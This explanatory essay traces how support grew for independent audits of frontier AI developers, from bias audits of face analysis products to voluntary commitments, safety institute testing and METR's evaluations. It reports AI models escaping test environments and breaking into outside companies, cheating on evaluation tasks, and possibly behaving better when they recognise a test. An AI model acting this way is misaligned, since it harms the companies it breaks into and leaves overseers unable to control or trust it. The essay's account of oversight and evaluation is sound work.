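# How agreement formed on independent auditing of AI developers

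## What is an independent AI audit, and what does an ecosystem of auditors need?

In an independent audit of an AI developer, also called a third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor its customer checks the developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish statements about how dangerous their models are, how well their safeguards work and how securely they store the models. Between 2020 and the end of 2026, researchers, advocacy groups, company leaders and lawmakers came to believe that outsiders should check such statements, and some legislatures wrote such checks into law.

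### Why a safety claim is hard to check

Outsiders can check some claims about AI without an auditor. When an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the results included machine-checkable proofs, which anyone can download and verify in minutes, as Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* points out. But most of the evidence needed to check a safety claim stays inside the company. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) called a falsifiable statement that people can test with evidence and argument a "verifiable claim", and observed that outsiders were often ill-equipped to judge whether a developer's conduct matched its principles.

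Users can send a model questions and read its answers, but they cannot examine its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or switch off the filters around it. Developers also keep their test records private. They summarise their tests in "system cards" that accompany a release, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the cards often omit the methods and sometimes do not name the outside testers. A reader cannot tell whether the developer left out a bad result. Outsiders also learn little about security, although a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of its safeguards. Developers also use models internally, including research versions and in-house tools with wider permissions than the public product, so the riskiest system may be one that customers never see.

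Some of this secrecy is justified. Details of how a company expects a biological attack to unfold could help an attacker, and model weights are valuable enough to steal. Publishing everything is therefore not a solution. Auditing instead lets an expert examine the confidential material under controlled conditions and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, without anyone noticing at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who campaign for independent verification, argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to report them.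 Holz likewise writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that outsiders had no way to discover or verify what had happened. That is slightly too strong for the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, though five more days passed before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing.

### Who does the checking, and what counts as an audit

Auditors in other fields classify reviews by who carries them out, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conventional scheme. In an internal review, or first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a customer review, or second-party audit, a buyer or someone the buyer hires examines the supplier, usually to check whether it has kept to the contract. In an independent audit, or third-party audit, an outside body carries out the review, typically against existing standards. The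 international standards body ISO draws similar distinctions and counts government agencies as third parties, in a definition reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways.

Papers use "third-party" in different ways, which causes confusion. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the European Union, classes paid contractors as second parties and keeps "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. By that definition, a firm that OpenAI hires to audit OpenAI is not a third party. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle position, allowing an auditor to accept the developer's fee if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The terms of the engagement matter more than the label. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may function no differently from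 internal review if the developer picks and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see, and if the findings have few consequences.

An audit also differs from several activities that often accompany it. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An auditor may run or repeat such tests, but can also examine the company's records and practices. Lam and colleagues add that an audit needs published criteria and a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, whereas a risk assessment can end in an open-ended list of concerns. Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail by any route the attackers can find. Certification is a formal statement that something meets a standard, and it may follow an audit. In a government inspection, officials do the checking themselves, often with legal powers to demand records.

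A compliance audit is a narrower audit of whether a company follows the law or its own safety framework, its published statement of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A developer with an undemanding framework can easily pass an audit against it. Some outside work is not a check on the developer at all. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that developers sometimes bring in outsiders mainly to add expertise or staff to their own testing.

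### One claim, followed through

Suppose a developer states that its new model gives no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Before anyone can check this claim, someone has to specify whether it is about helping a novice or a trained virologist, whether "help" means more than a search engine and a textbook would give, and whether the claim covers the public product with its filters or the underlying model. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) describes companies that test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then overstate the results. A score on such questions is weak evidence about whether the model would help someone make progress in a laboratory.

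**Internal review** can in principle establish the most about a model, because the developer's staff can test every version, remove the safeguards and hire biologists for months. But outsiders receive only the conclusion, and the company reporting it wants to release the model.

**A customer**, such as a drug company, could confirm that the product refuses dangerous requests inside the customer's own software. It would learn nothing about the versions other customers use and has no particular reason to care about them.

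**An outside model evaluation** brings in specialists with their own private test questions. If they have three weeks and the same access as a paying user, the most they can honestly report is that they found no evidence in that time that the model gives dangerous help, though a more skilful questioner might still obtain it. To estimate the worst case, they would also need a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for deception, warns that a model that can tell a test from real use may behave more safely in the test.

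**Red-teaming** is better for refuting the claim than for supporting it. A single attack that gets past the filters and extracts a working protocol disproves it. If every attack fails, the developer learns only that this team didn't succeed in the hours it had.

**An independent audit** would start from the developer's evidence. The auditors could rerun a sample of the biology tests, confirm that the model the company tested is the one it released, read the record of the release decision and interview the people who made it. They could find out which employees can use the unfiltered version and how the company protects the model's weights. They could then report whether the tests ran as described, whether the results support the wording of the claim and whether the company followed its own release rule. Lam and colleagues prefer this kind of check to having auditors do all the testing themselves,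 because people who run tests are not independent enough to judge them. They concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping.

Even a months-long audit would miss problems in systems the auditors did not sample, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud, according to the 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. They propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels. Only the highest is meant to withstand a company determined to deceive, and they judged it infeasible at the time. Audits are also limited by the science of testing. If nobody knows how to measure "meaningful help" properly, an audit can confirm that a company ran its test faithfully even though the test is poor.

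**Certification** would turn the auditors' conclusion into a mark that buyers can read at a glance. The mark would apply only to the version and settings the auditors examined. Developers often change filters, tools and models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want certificates to lapse when the underlying conditions change.

**Government inspectors** could bring classified knowledge about weapons and, where a statute allows it, the power to compel disclosure. But most governments struggle to recruit and keep the specialists they need. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that works on AI testing and standards, and Britain's AI Security Institute have both tested models before release. Developers took part voluntarily, so these were model evaluations, not inspections.

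### What auditors depend on

The auditors and everything they need to do this work make up an audit ecosystem. The usual comparison is with company accounts. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball imagines a law that requires companies to publish financial statements in a world without auditors. Walmart could comply by reporting its income, and nobody outside could tell whether the figure was right. In the actual American system, listed companies must undergo regular audits against common standards. Accredited auditors see the books and internal controls, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a public-interest body, oversees the auditors. Investors can then use the accounts without inspecting the company themselves. AI auditing needs its own version of each of these parts, because each does a different job.

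Auditors first need shared standards, because without them each auditor uses different criteria and nobody can compare the results. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in January 2026 that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria existed for frontier AI. Auditors next need access, because those who see only what the developer chooses to show end up repeating the developer's account. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems for products ranging from toys to medical devices and found that all of them gave auditors some way to get confidential information.

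The work also needs trained people. The biological claim alone calls for expertise in virology, model testing, computer security and corporate governance, and a team without one of these will miss problems that require it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described existing work on AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Accreditation, a formal finding by a higher body that an auditor is competent and independent, helps outsiders judge which auditors to believe. Without it, a developer can seek out a lenient auditor. In the systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed, accreditation existed wherever the audited company chose and paid its own independent auditor. Rules that auditors write for themselves are a weaker substitute. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing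 Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the forum's employment check overlooks recent jobs at the developer and pending job offers.

Auditors also need steady funding, or there will be few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. If the money comes only from developers, auditors have a reason to please them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers pay fees into a federal clearinghouse, which would assign the auditors.

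Audits benefit the public only if their findings are reported and have consequences. Lam and colleagues note that most audits of algorithms stay unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements, and outsiders can't get assurance from findings they can't read. A developer can file the report and release the model anyway if a bad finding has no consequences for it. Auditors must face consequences too. In finance, regulators can fine auditors who break the independence rules or bar them from the industry.

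### Four levels of agreement

People who say that "everyone agrees" on AI audits may mean quite different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

| What people agree on | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Audits are desirable | Public statements of support from groups with different interests, including the companies that would face the audits |
| How to design them | The same answers, in proposals from different camps, on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, which standard applies and who reads the report |
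| The law should require them | Support for specific bills that impose a duty, and enacted statutes with dates and penalties |
| They take place, with effect | Reports by named auditors that state their access and findings, and developers that changed something as a result |

Evidence for one level is often taken as evidence for the next. The Federation of American Scientists writes of a "growing consensus" on independent oversight and testing before release. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), refers to a "growing chorus" of calls for independent assessment. Both phrases describe the first level. CDT's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), lists designs that are hard to reconcile: audits of particular uses, a market of private verifiers (often called independent verification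 organisations, or IVOs), a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside reviewers who sit within the companies.

A legal duty to audit does not guarantee results either. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of AI hiring tools, but according to CDT, its scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

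## How did researchers come to favour outside audits of AI?

Support for outside audits of AI developed among two groups of researchers with different worries. One group studied discrimination by systems already in use, such as face analysis software and tools that screen job applicants. The other worried that AI developers were making promises about safety and ethics that nobody could check. By 2023, people in both groups wanted outsiders to examine AI systems, though they differed somewhat on who those outsiders should be.

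### Testing products for discrimination

Social scientists have long run audit studies to detect discrimination, and in the 2010s journalists and academics began to run them on software. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score sold by Northpointe to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, recounts that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

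Two years later, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two standard sets of test photographs, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each face's skin type on a six-type scale, and the researchers grouped the types into "lighter" and "darker". They ran every portrait through each product and compared the error rates.

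| Product (tested in 2017) | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have advertised its product as 94% accurate overall, even though it got one in five darker-skinned women wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poor photographs explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin tones. On those, Microsoft's product made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women, but its error rate on darker-skinned women was 24%.

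The researchers needed no permission to test the products, because all three companies offered them to the public. By a strict definition, the study was barely an independent audit, because no published standard set an acceptable error rate and Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies tested.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. Microsoft, IBM and Face++, the three companies named in the original audit, had all released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft had announced its improvements that June, as Corbett and Vanian (2018) reported in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*. The error rate on darker-skinned women was 31% for Amazon's product and 22.5% for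 Kairos's, about as high as the rates for the first three companies in 2017.

This is decent evidence, though not proof, that companies improve their products when public criticism names them. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison can't show whether they were also improving. The named companies may already have had upgrades under way, and they knew the design of the test they improved on. The poor results at Amazon and Kairos are just as informative, since both could have read *Gender Shades* and tested their own products. Volunteer auditors put pressure on whichever companies they happen to pick.

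The study also affected official testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested face recognition products for years without comparing demographic groups. Raji and colleagues consider this a failure of official auditing that lasted until outsiders intervened. When NIST did compare them, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

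Companies soon began to hire auditors themselves, and those audits were less convincing. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation for one assessment but did not test HireVue's data or models, and readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. HireVue's competitor pymetrics let outside researchers examine its code, but it paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. When pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit", many researchers in the field objected in an open letter.

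### Promises that nobody could verify

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published that April, treated the difficulty of checking such promises as a problem for developers as well as for the public. A careful developer may have no way to show that it is careful. Its competitors can't tell either, and if each suspects the others of cutting corners, each has a reason to do the same. Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel. They argued that passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, technical norms and institutions that support safety, rather than because of the maker's publicity.

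"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" made ten recommendations for making AI developers' claims easier to check. The first was third-party auditing, and others included rewards for people who find flaws and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

The researchers only asked developers, civil society groups and policymakers to create a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. They did not ask companies to submit to audits or legislatures to require them. They were cautious because nobody had established techniques for auditing AI, someone would have to pay for the audits, and AI methods varied so much that they doubted a general licence for auditors would work.

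They also left open who the auditor would be. It could be an independent body with government-backed powers to punish, a group of government agencies, a private expert organisation, or even a company's own staff, provided that the company published some of the results. The last option is a form of self-assessment. They also discussed a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a certain level of safety, and private bodies compete to design and carry out the detailed oversight. They wanted private auditing to complement government regulation, not replace it. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, was still campaigning for independent verification in 2026, and Miles Brundage, the lead author, also led the January 2026 paper that proposed grades of audit.

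The report had 59 authors from 30 institutions. Ten, including Brundage, gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and others worked at Google, Intel, universities and think tanks. So employees of the companies that would face audits helped to develop the idea from early on. But according to a note on the first page, being listed as an author did not mean endorsing everything in the report, except for the five corresponding authors. The list shows that people across the field thought unverifiable claims were worth working on, but it is weaker evidence that they all wanted audits.

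### Lessons from other industries

Deborah Raji, who had co-written the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, looked for ways to keep audits from becoming a formality. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), she and Stanford's Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho compared 13 audit and inspection schemes, mostly American, and gathered research on what makes such schemes work. They thought AI policy was heading the wrong way because most proposals described internal audits that companies would carry out, pay for and control. They divided the design of an audit system into five parts.

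An audit scheme first has to settle whom to audit and for what. Some schemes cover everyone, while others save money by following up complaints. Complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes would do at later inspections, but complaints can also mislead, because people in poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less about things like bad streets. The researchers suggested a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, with some correction for who tends to report. They also wanted auditors to have narrow questions. An auditor can work out whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, but "Is there bias?" is too vague to answer.

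The best evidence concerns auditors' independence. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the factories they audited did. Car owners tend to abandon emissions testing stations that fail their cars, which rewards lenient stations. Stations with more services to sell are also more likely to pass cars that should fail. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Requiring auditors to rotate could address this, though the evidence is mixed because a new auditor also knows less about the company. For AI, the researchers favoured having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or having a central fund pay for the audit. They also suggested an oversight board modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors.

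The researchers judged lack of access to be the greatest weakness in AI auditing. They warned against letting the company control what auditors see. One study found that the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations when it monitored working conditions for clients, and attributed this partly to managers screening the information and interviews in advance. Surprise visits help in some settings. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during periods when inspectors came.

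Professional standards should make different auditors reach the same result. In one study, food inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more consistent. But very detailed rules can backfire by turning auditors into box-tickers. The researchers preferred accreditation to government licences because studies of accountants, dentists and teachers had found little clear benefit from stricter licensing, and licences tend to reduce the supply of workers.

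The researchers also proposed a register of all audit reports, with summaries open to the public or to vetted readers, so that a company could not hide a bad result. They did not think full publication was always best. The American board that inspects audit firms keeps some of its criticisms private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months, which gives the firm a reason to act. Public grading can also cause problems. A study of restaurant grading in ten jurisdictions found inflated and inconsistent grades, and grading left inspectors less time for serious hazards.

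Raji and colleagues admitted that their evidence was selective and that the five parts might depend on one another. For example, good access may achieve nothing if the auditor isn't independent. The findings about pay probably apply to AI better than those about training. An auditor who wants repeat business has the same reason to be lenient whether the client runs a factory or trains a language model. Training helps food inspectors because they have a health code to learn, and AI auditors had no comparable code.

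### How much support did the surveys find?

*Who Audits the Auditors?* gave the first broad picture of the people who audit algorithms. The researchers identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some role in the field, interviewed ten of its leaders and received 152 survey responses. About 95% of respondents thought the law should require audits, with 53% wanting them only for high-stakes systems and 42% for all AI systems. Most (82%) wanted the law to require disclosure of the results, but 42% wanted the full code, methods and outcomes published and 39% wanted only the key metrics. Respondents divided almost evenly on whether the law should define an audit (47%) or only provide standards and guidelines (53%).

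These figures come from people the researchers picked for their connection to auditing, so strong support for audits is no surprise. Most respondents were not auditors. Only 56 had ever taken part in an audit, 11 of them as independent auditors. About four in five responses came from the United States, Britain or the European Union.

Among auditors, 80% said they had recommended changes that the company never made. Of the 43 asked about unmet needs, 65% lacked any commitment from the company to fix the problems they found. Only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools. Most supported publication in principle, but when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four supplied audit results, and several cited confidentiality agreements. The greatest obstacle was getting companies to agree to an audit. Several interviewees said that company lawyers preferred not to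 know about discrimination, because knowing could create legal liability.

The respondents also disagreed with some of the advice in *Outsider Oversight*. Accrediting auditors was among their least popular ideas, and 75 respondents ranked it last. The researchers who ran the survey still recommended considering it, though they warned that it could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. Among respondents, 73% wanted separate agencies to regulate audits in their own fields, which fits poorly with a single oversight board.

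In the spring of 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a different set of experts for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), asking what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 (55.4%) replied, and each rated up to 50 statements. Some 98% agreed that the companies "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", and the average score was 1.8 on a scale from −2 to 2. Audits of how the companies govern themselves scored lower, at 1.3.

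The sample leaned towards people close to the companies. It included 25 respondents from AI companies, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society groups. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and five had co-written the 2020 report. Two of the survey's researchers had also co-written that report. None of the 33 named respondents had written *Gender Shades*, its follow-up or *Outsider Oversight*. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. They suggested that later surveys include people from safety engineering, the social study of technology, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

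Respondents were also rating a single sentence, and the researchers suspected that such abstract statements had raised agreement. The sentence left open who would pay the auditor, what the auditor could see and what would follow from a bad result. It did specify that the company would commission the audit, an arrangement Raji and colleagues had warned about a year earlier. The 98% therefore shows that a small and well-connected group liked the idea of audits, but not that they agreed on a design or wanted a law.

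### Harms, access and the choice of auditor

The discrimination researchers mostly measured harm from products already on sale, and they could identify the people it affected. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommended involving those people directly, although only 41% of the auditors who answered called this critical. The experts in the 2023 survey were more concerned with what a powerful model might do once released, so they wanted audits before release. They gave one of their lowest scores, 0.9, to the idea that companies should notify the people a model would harm. The 2020 report addressed concerns from both groups, covering fairness and privacy as well as safety and security.

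These concerns called for different kinds of access. A researcher can find discrimination by sending test cases to a public product or collecting data from a website, and mainly needs legal protection. New York University researchers who studied advertising on Facebook received a cease-and-desist letter, and a journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* named an American anti-hacking law as the profession's "biggest barrier". But nobody can examine an unreleased model from outside, so checking it requires either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. Raji and colleagues pointed to a compromise already in use for face recognition, in which companies run their models through a special interface so that NIST can test them without exposing them.

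The groups also had different auditors in mind. Raji and colleagues wanted journalists, law firms and public interest groups to qualify alongside academics, because academics might pursue questions that are new to science but of little use to the people affected. *Addressing the regulatory gap* made a similar case for Europe in 2024, calling audits by researchers and civil society vital. The 2020 report leaned more towards specialist bodies with privileged access to secrets, and few community groups could meet the security requirements for that work. Neither group controlled who would enter the field. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) found that established audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital were largely driving it.

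## What did voluntary outside testing achieve between 2023 and 2025?

While researchers debated who should audit AI, a few leading developers began letting outsiders test their models before release, although no law required it. In early 2023 OpenAI gave testers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, pre-release access to GPT-4. They tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It did badly, but the experiments were preliminary. The testers had not seen the final version, and nobody had trained the model for this task, which might have improved its performance. The team later became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tested many of the most capable models.

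### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised "internal and external red-teaming" of major new models, "drawing on independent domain experts". They also promised rewards for outsiders who reported flaws. The official announcement, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, described testing "carried out in part by independent experts".

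The companies could still choose the experts and decide how much time to give them and what to let them see. They agreed to publish the results of adversarial tests themselves, but did not promise to let the experts publish anything. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The July commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they did not cover the products people were using. A company some way behind the leaders could have kept releasing new models that the commitments did not cover. Eight more companies joined in September under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which applied instead to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The White House called the July promises a first step towards binding obligations and expected them to last until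 regulation replaced them.

All the original signatories of the White House commitments told MLex, a news service that covers regulation, that they were running internal and external security tests before release. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each of the 16 eventual signatories on what it had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

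A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Most of the commitments did not require publication, security teams have good reasons not to disclose their work, and some signatories hardly develop models. But the White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance, so the public could not tell whether a company that published nothing was doing what it had promised. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them and require companies to publish it.

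Governments took on a larger role in outside testing in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The participating governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", according to the UK government's chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). They wanted tests before and after release, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests. The UK government presented this as a move away from relying on companies alone to judge whether their models were safe. The move changed who did the testing, but the statement gave no government a right to see a model or stop its release, and developers kept the responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing".

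At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 organisations, including Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu.ai in China, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. They agreed that risk assessments should consider internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders helped to assess their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them.

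Checking the last of these is now called a compliance audit, so by 2024 the companies had acknowledged that outsiders might check whether they followed their own rules, but had not agreed to let anyone do it. A company could satisfy the commitment by explaining that it involved no outsiders.

The Seoul promises changed what companies published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These policies gave future auditors standards to check companies against, though each company wrote its own. Enforcement still relied on persuasion. The minister Clark (2025), asked in parliament what the British government was doing to make signatories honour their commitments, answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government expected them to "stand by their agreements" and that the institute was discussing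 the frameworks with developers.

### Testing by the British and American institutes

The United States had set up its own AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would receive major new models from each company "prior to and following their public release" and suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

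That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. They gave it tools such as a command line and let it work through tasks step by step. In most areas of practical biology, the model without tools did significantly worse than human experts. With tools, it beat the experts at questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute kept its own biology findings private.

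US AISI and UK AISI then tested OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. On 40 problems from public hacking competitions, o1 solved 45% in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. The version the institutes received lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adapted their software. The institutes warned that a version better at using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions of o1.

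Both reports carried a disclaimer that the results did not indicate whether the model was safe or suitable for release. The disclaimer reflected a limit of testing as well as legal caution. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a more skilful user may succeed where the testers failed. Nobody can therefore be certain how far beyond that result a developer's precautions need to go. The institutes had only a limited period with each model and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected users to find techniques they had missed.

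### What METR could find out, and what it had to assume

METR ran into the same problem when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The model did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's abilities. Small changes to the software around the model had improved its performance substantially, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable. METR had only about ten days, so it could not tell how much better the model would have done with further work.

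By November 2025, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had developed a way to argue for an upper bound on a model's abilities. It gave the model software tasks, estimated how long each would take a skilled person, and calculated the task length at which the model succeeded half the time. This "time horizon" was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR then projected OpenAI's past rate of improvement forward on pessimistic assumptions and got a horizon of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. It judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon could not speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on its own while evading shutdown, the two dangers it was studying. METR concluded that further development along the same trend posed little risk of either over the next six months. It did not assess other risks, such as help with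 biological weapons.

This argument fails if the measured time horizon is far too low, for example because the model hid its abilities or OpenAI had better tools that METR never saw, so METR sent OpenAI a list of questions. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning, and had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had not verified them.

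METR used another model to search 385 test runs for cheating, reviewed the 27 suspicious ones by hand and judged that 14 involved real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the tested model's estimated time horizon by about an hour. METR also looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 records that included the tested model's reasoning, and found none. But it thought the model could easily have recognised the tasks as tests, the problem Apollo Research has warned about.

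The work took two weeks. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and a later one on the 7th. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected the later version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. On the 14th it sent OpenAI a draft.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

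This is the best-documented case from the period, and it shows why many people came to want audits as well as tests. METR tested carefully, but its conclusion depended partly on facts about OpenAI's training and internal tools that only someone with access to the company's records and staff could check.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers received no early access. They could test public products, but a company might suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they tested models in good faith and reported flaws through established procedures for disclosing security weaknesses. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from suspending these researchers' accounts.

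The proposal's most important condition was that companies should not have "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves, and a company embarrassed by a finding has a reason to decide against the researcher. The protection would mainly help people studying released products, such as those who had exposed discrimination in face analysis software.

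### The American government considers mandatory audits

Also in March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, recommended going beyond voluntary promises. The agency had asked the public in April 2023 how to hold AI companies accountable and received more than 1,400 responses. It published its conclusions in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, whose principal author was Goodman (2024).

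NTIA (2024) called for more transparency, independent evaluations and consequences for companies that imposed unacceptable risks or made unfounded claims. The agency also recommended independent audits and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI, and possibly a national register of high-risk uses, according to Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024). Alan Davidson, who led the agency, told reporters that "the government ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems" and compared them with the financial audits of listed companies (Roll Call, *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, 2024).

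Davidson's examples were systems that directly affect people's physical safety or health, whereas the White House commitments picked out models by how powerful they were. His approach might require an audit of a modest program that sets drug doses, but not of a powerful general-purpose model until someone used it for something dangerous. Both approaches had support, so two people could agree that "high-risk AI" needed audits while having different systems in mind.

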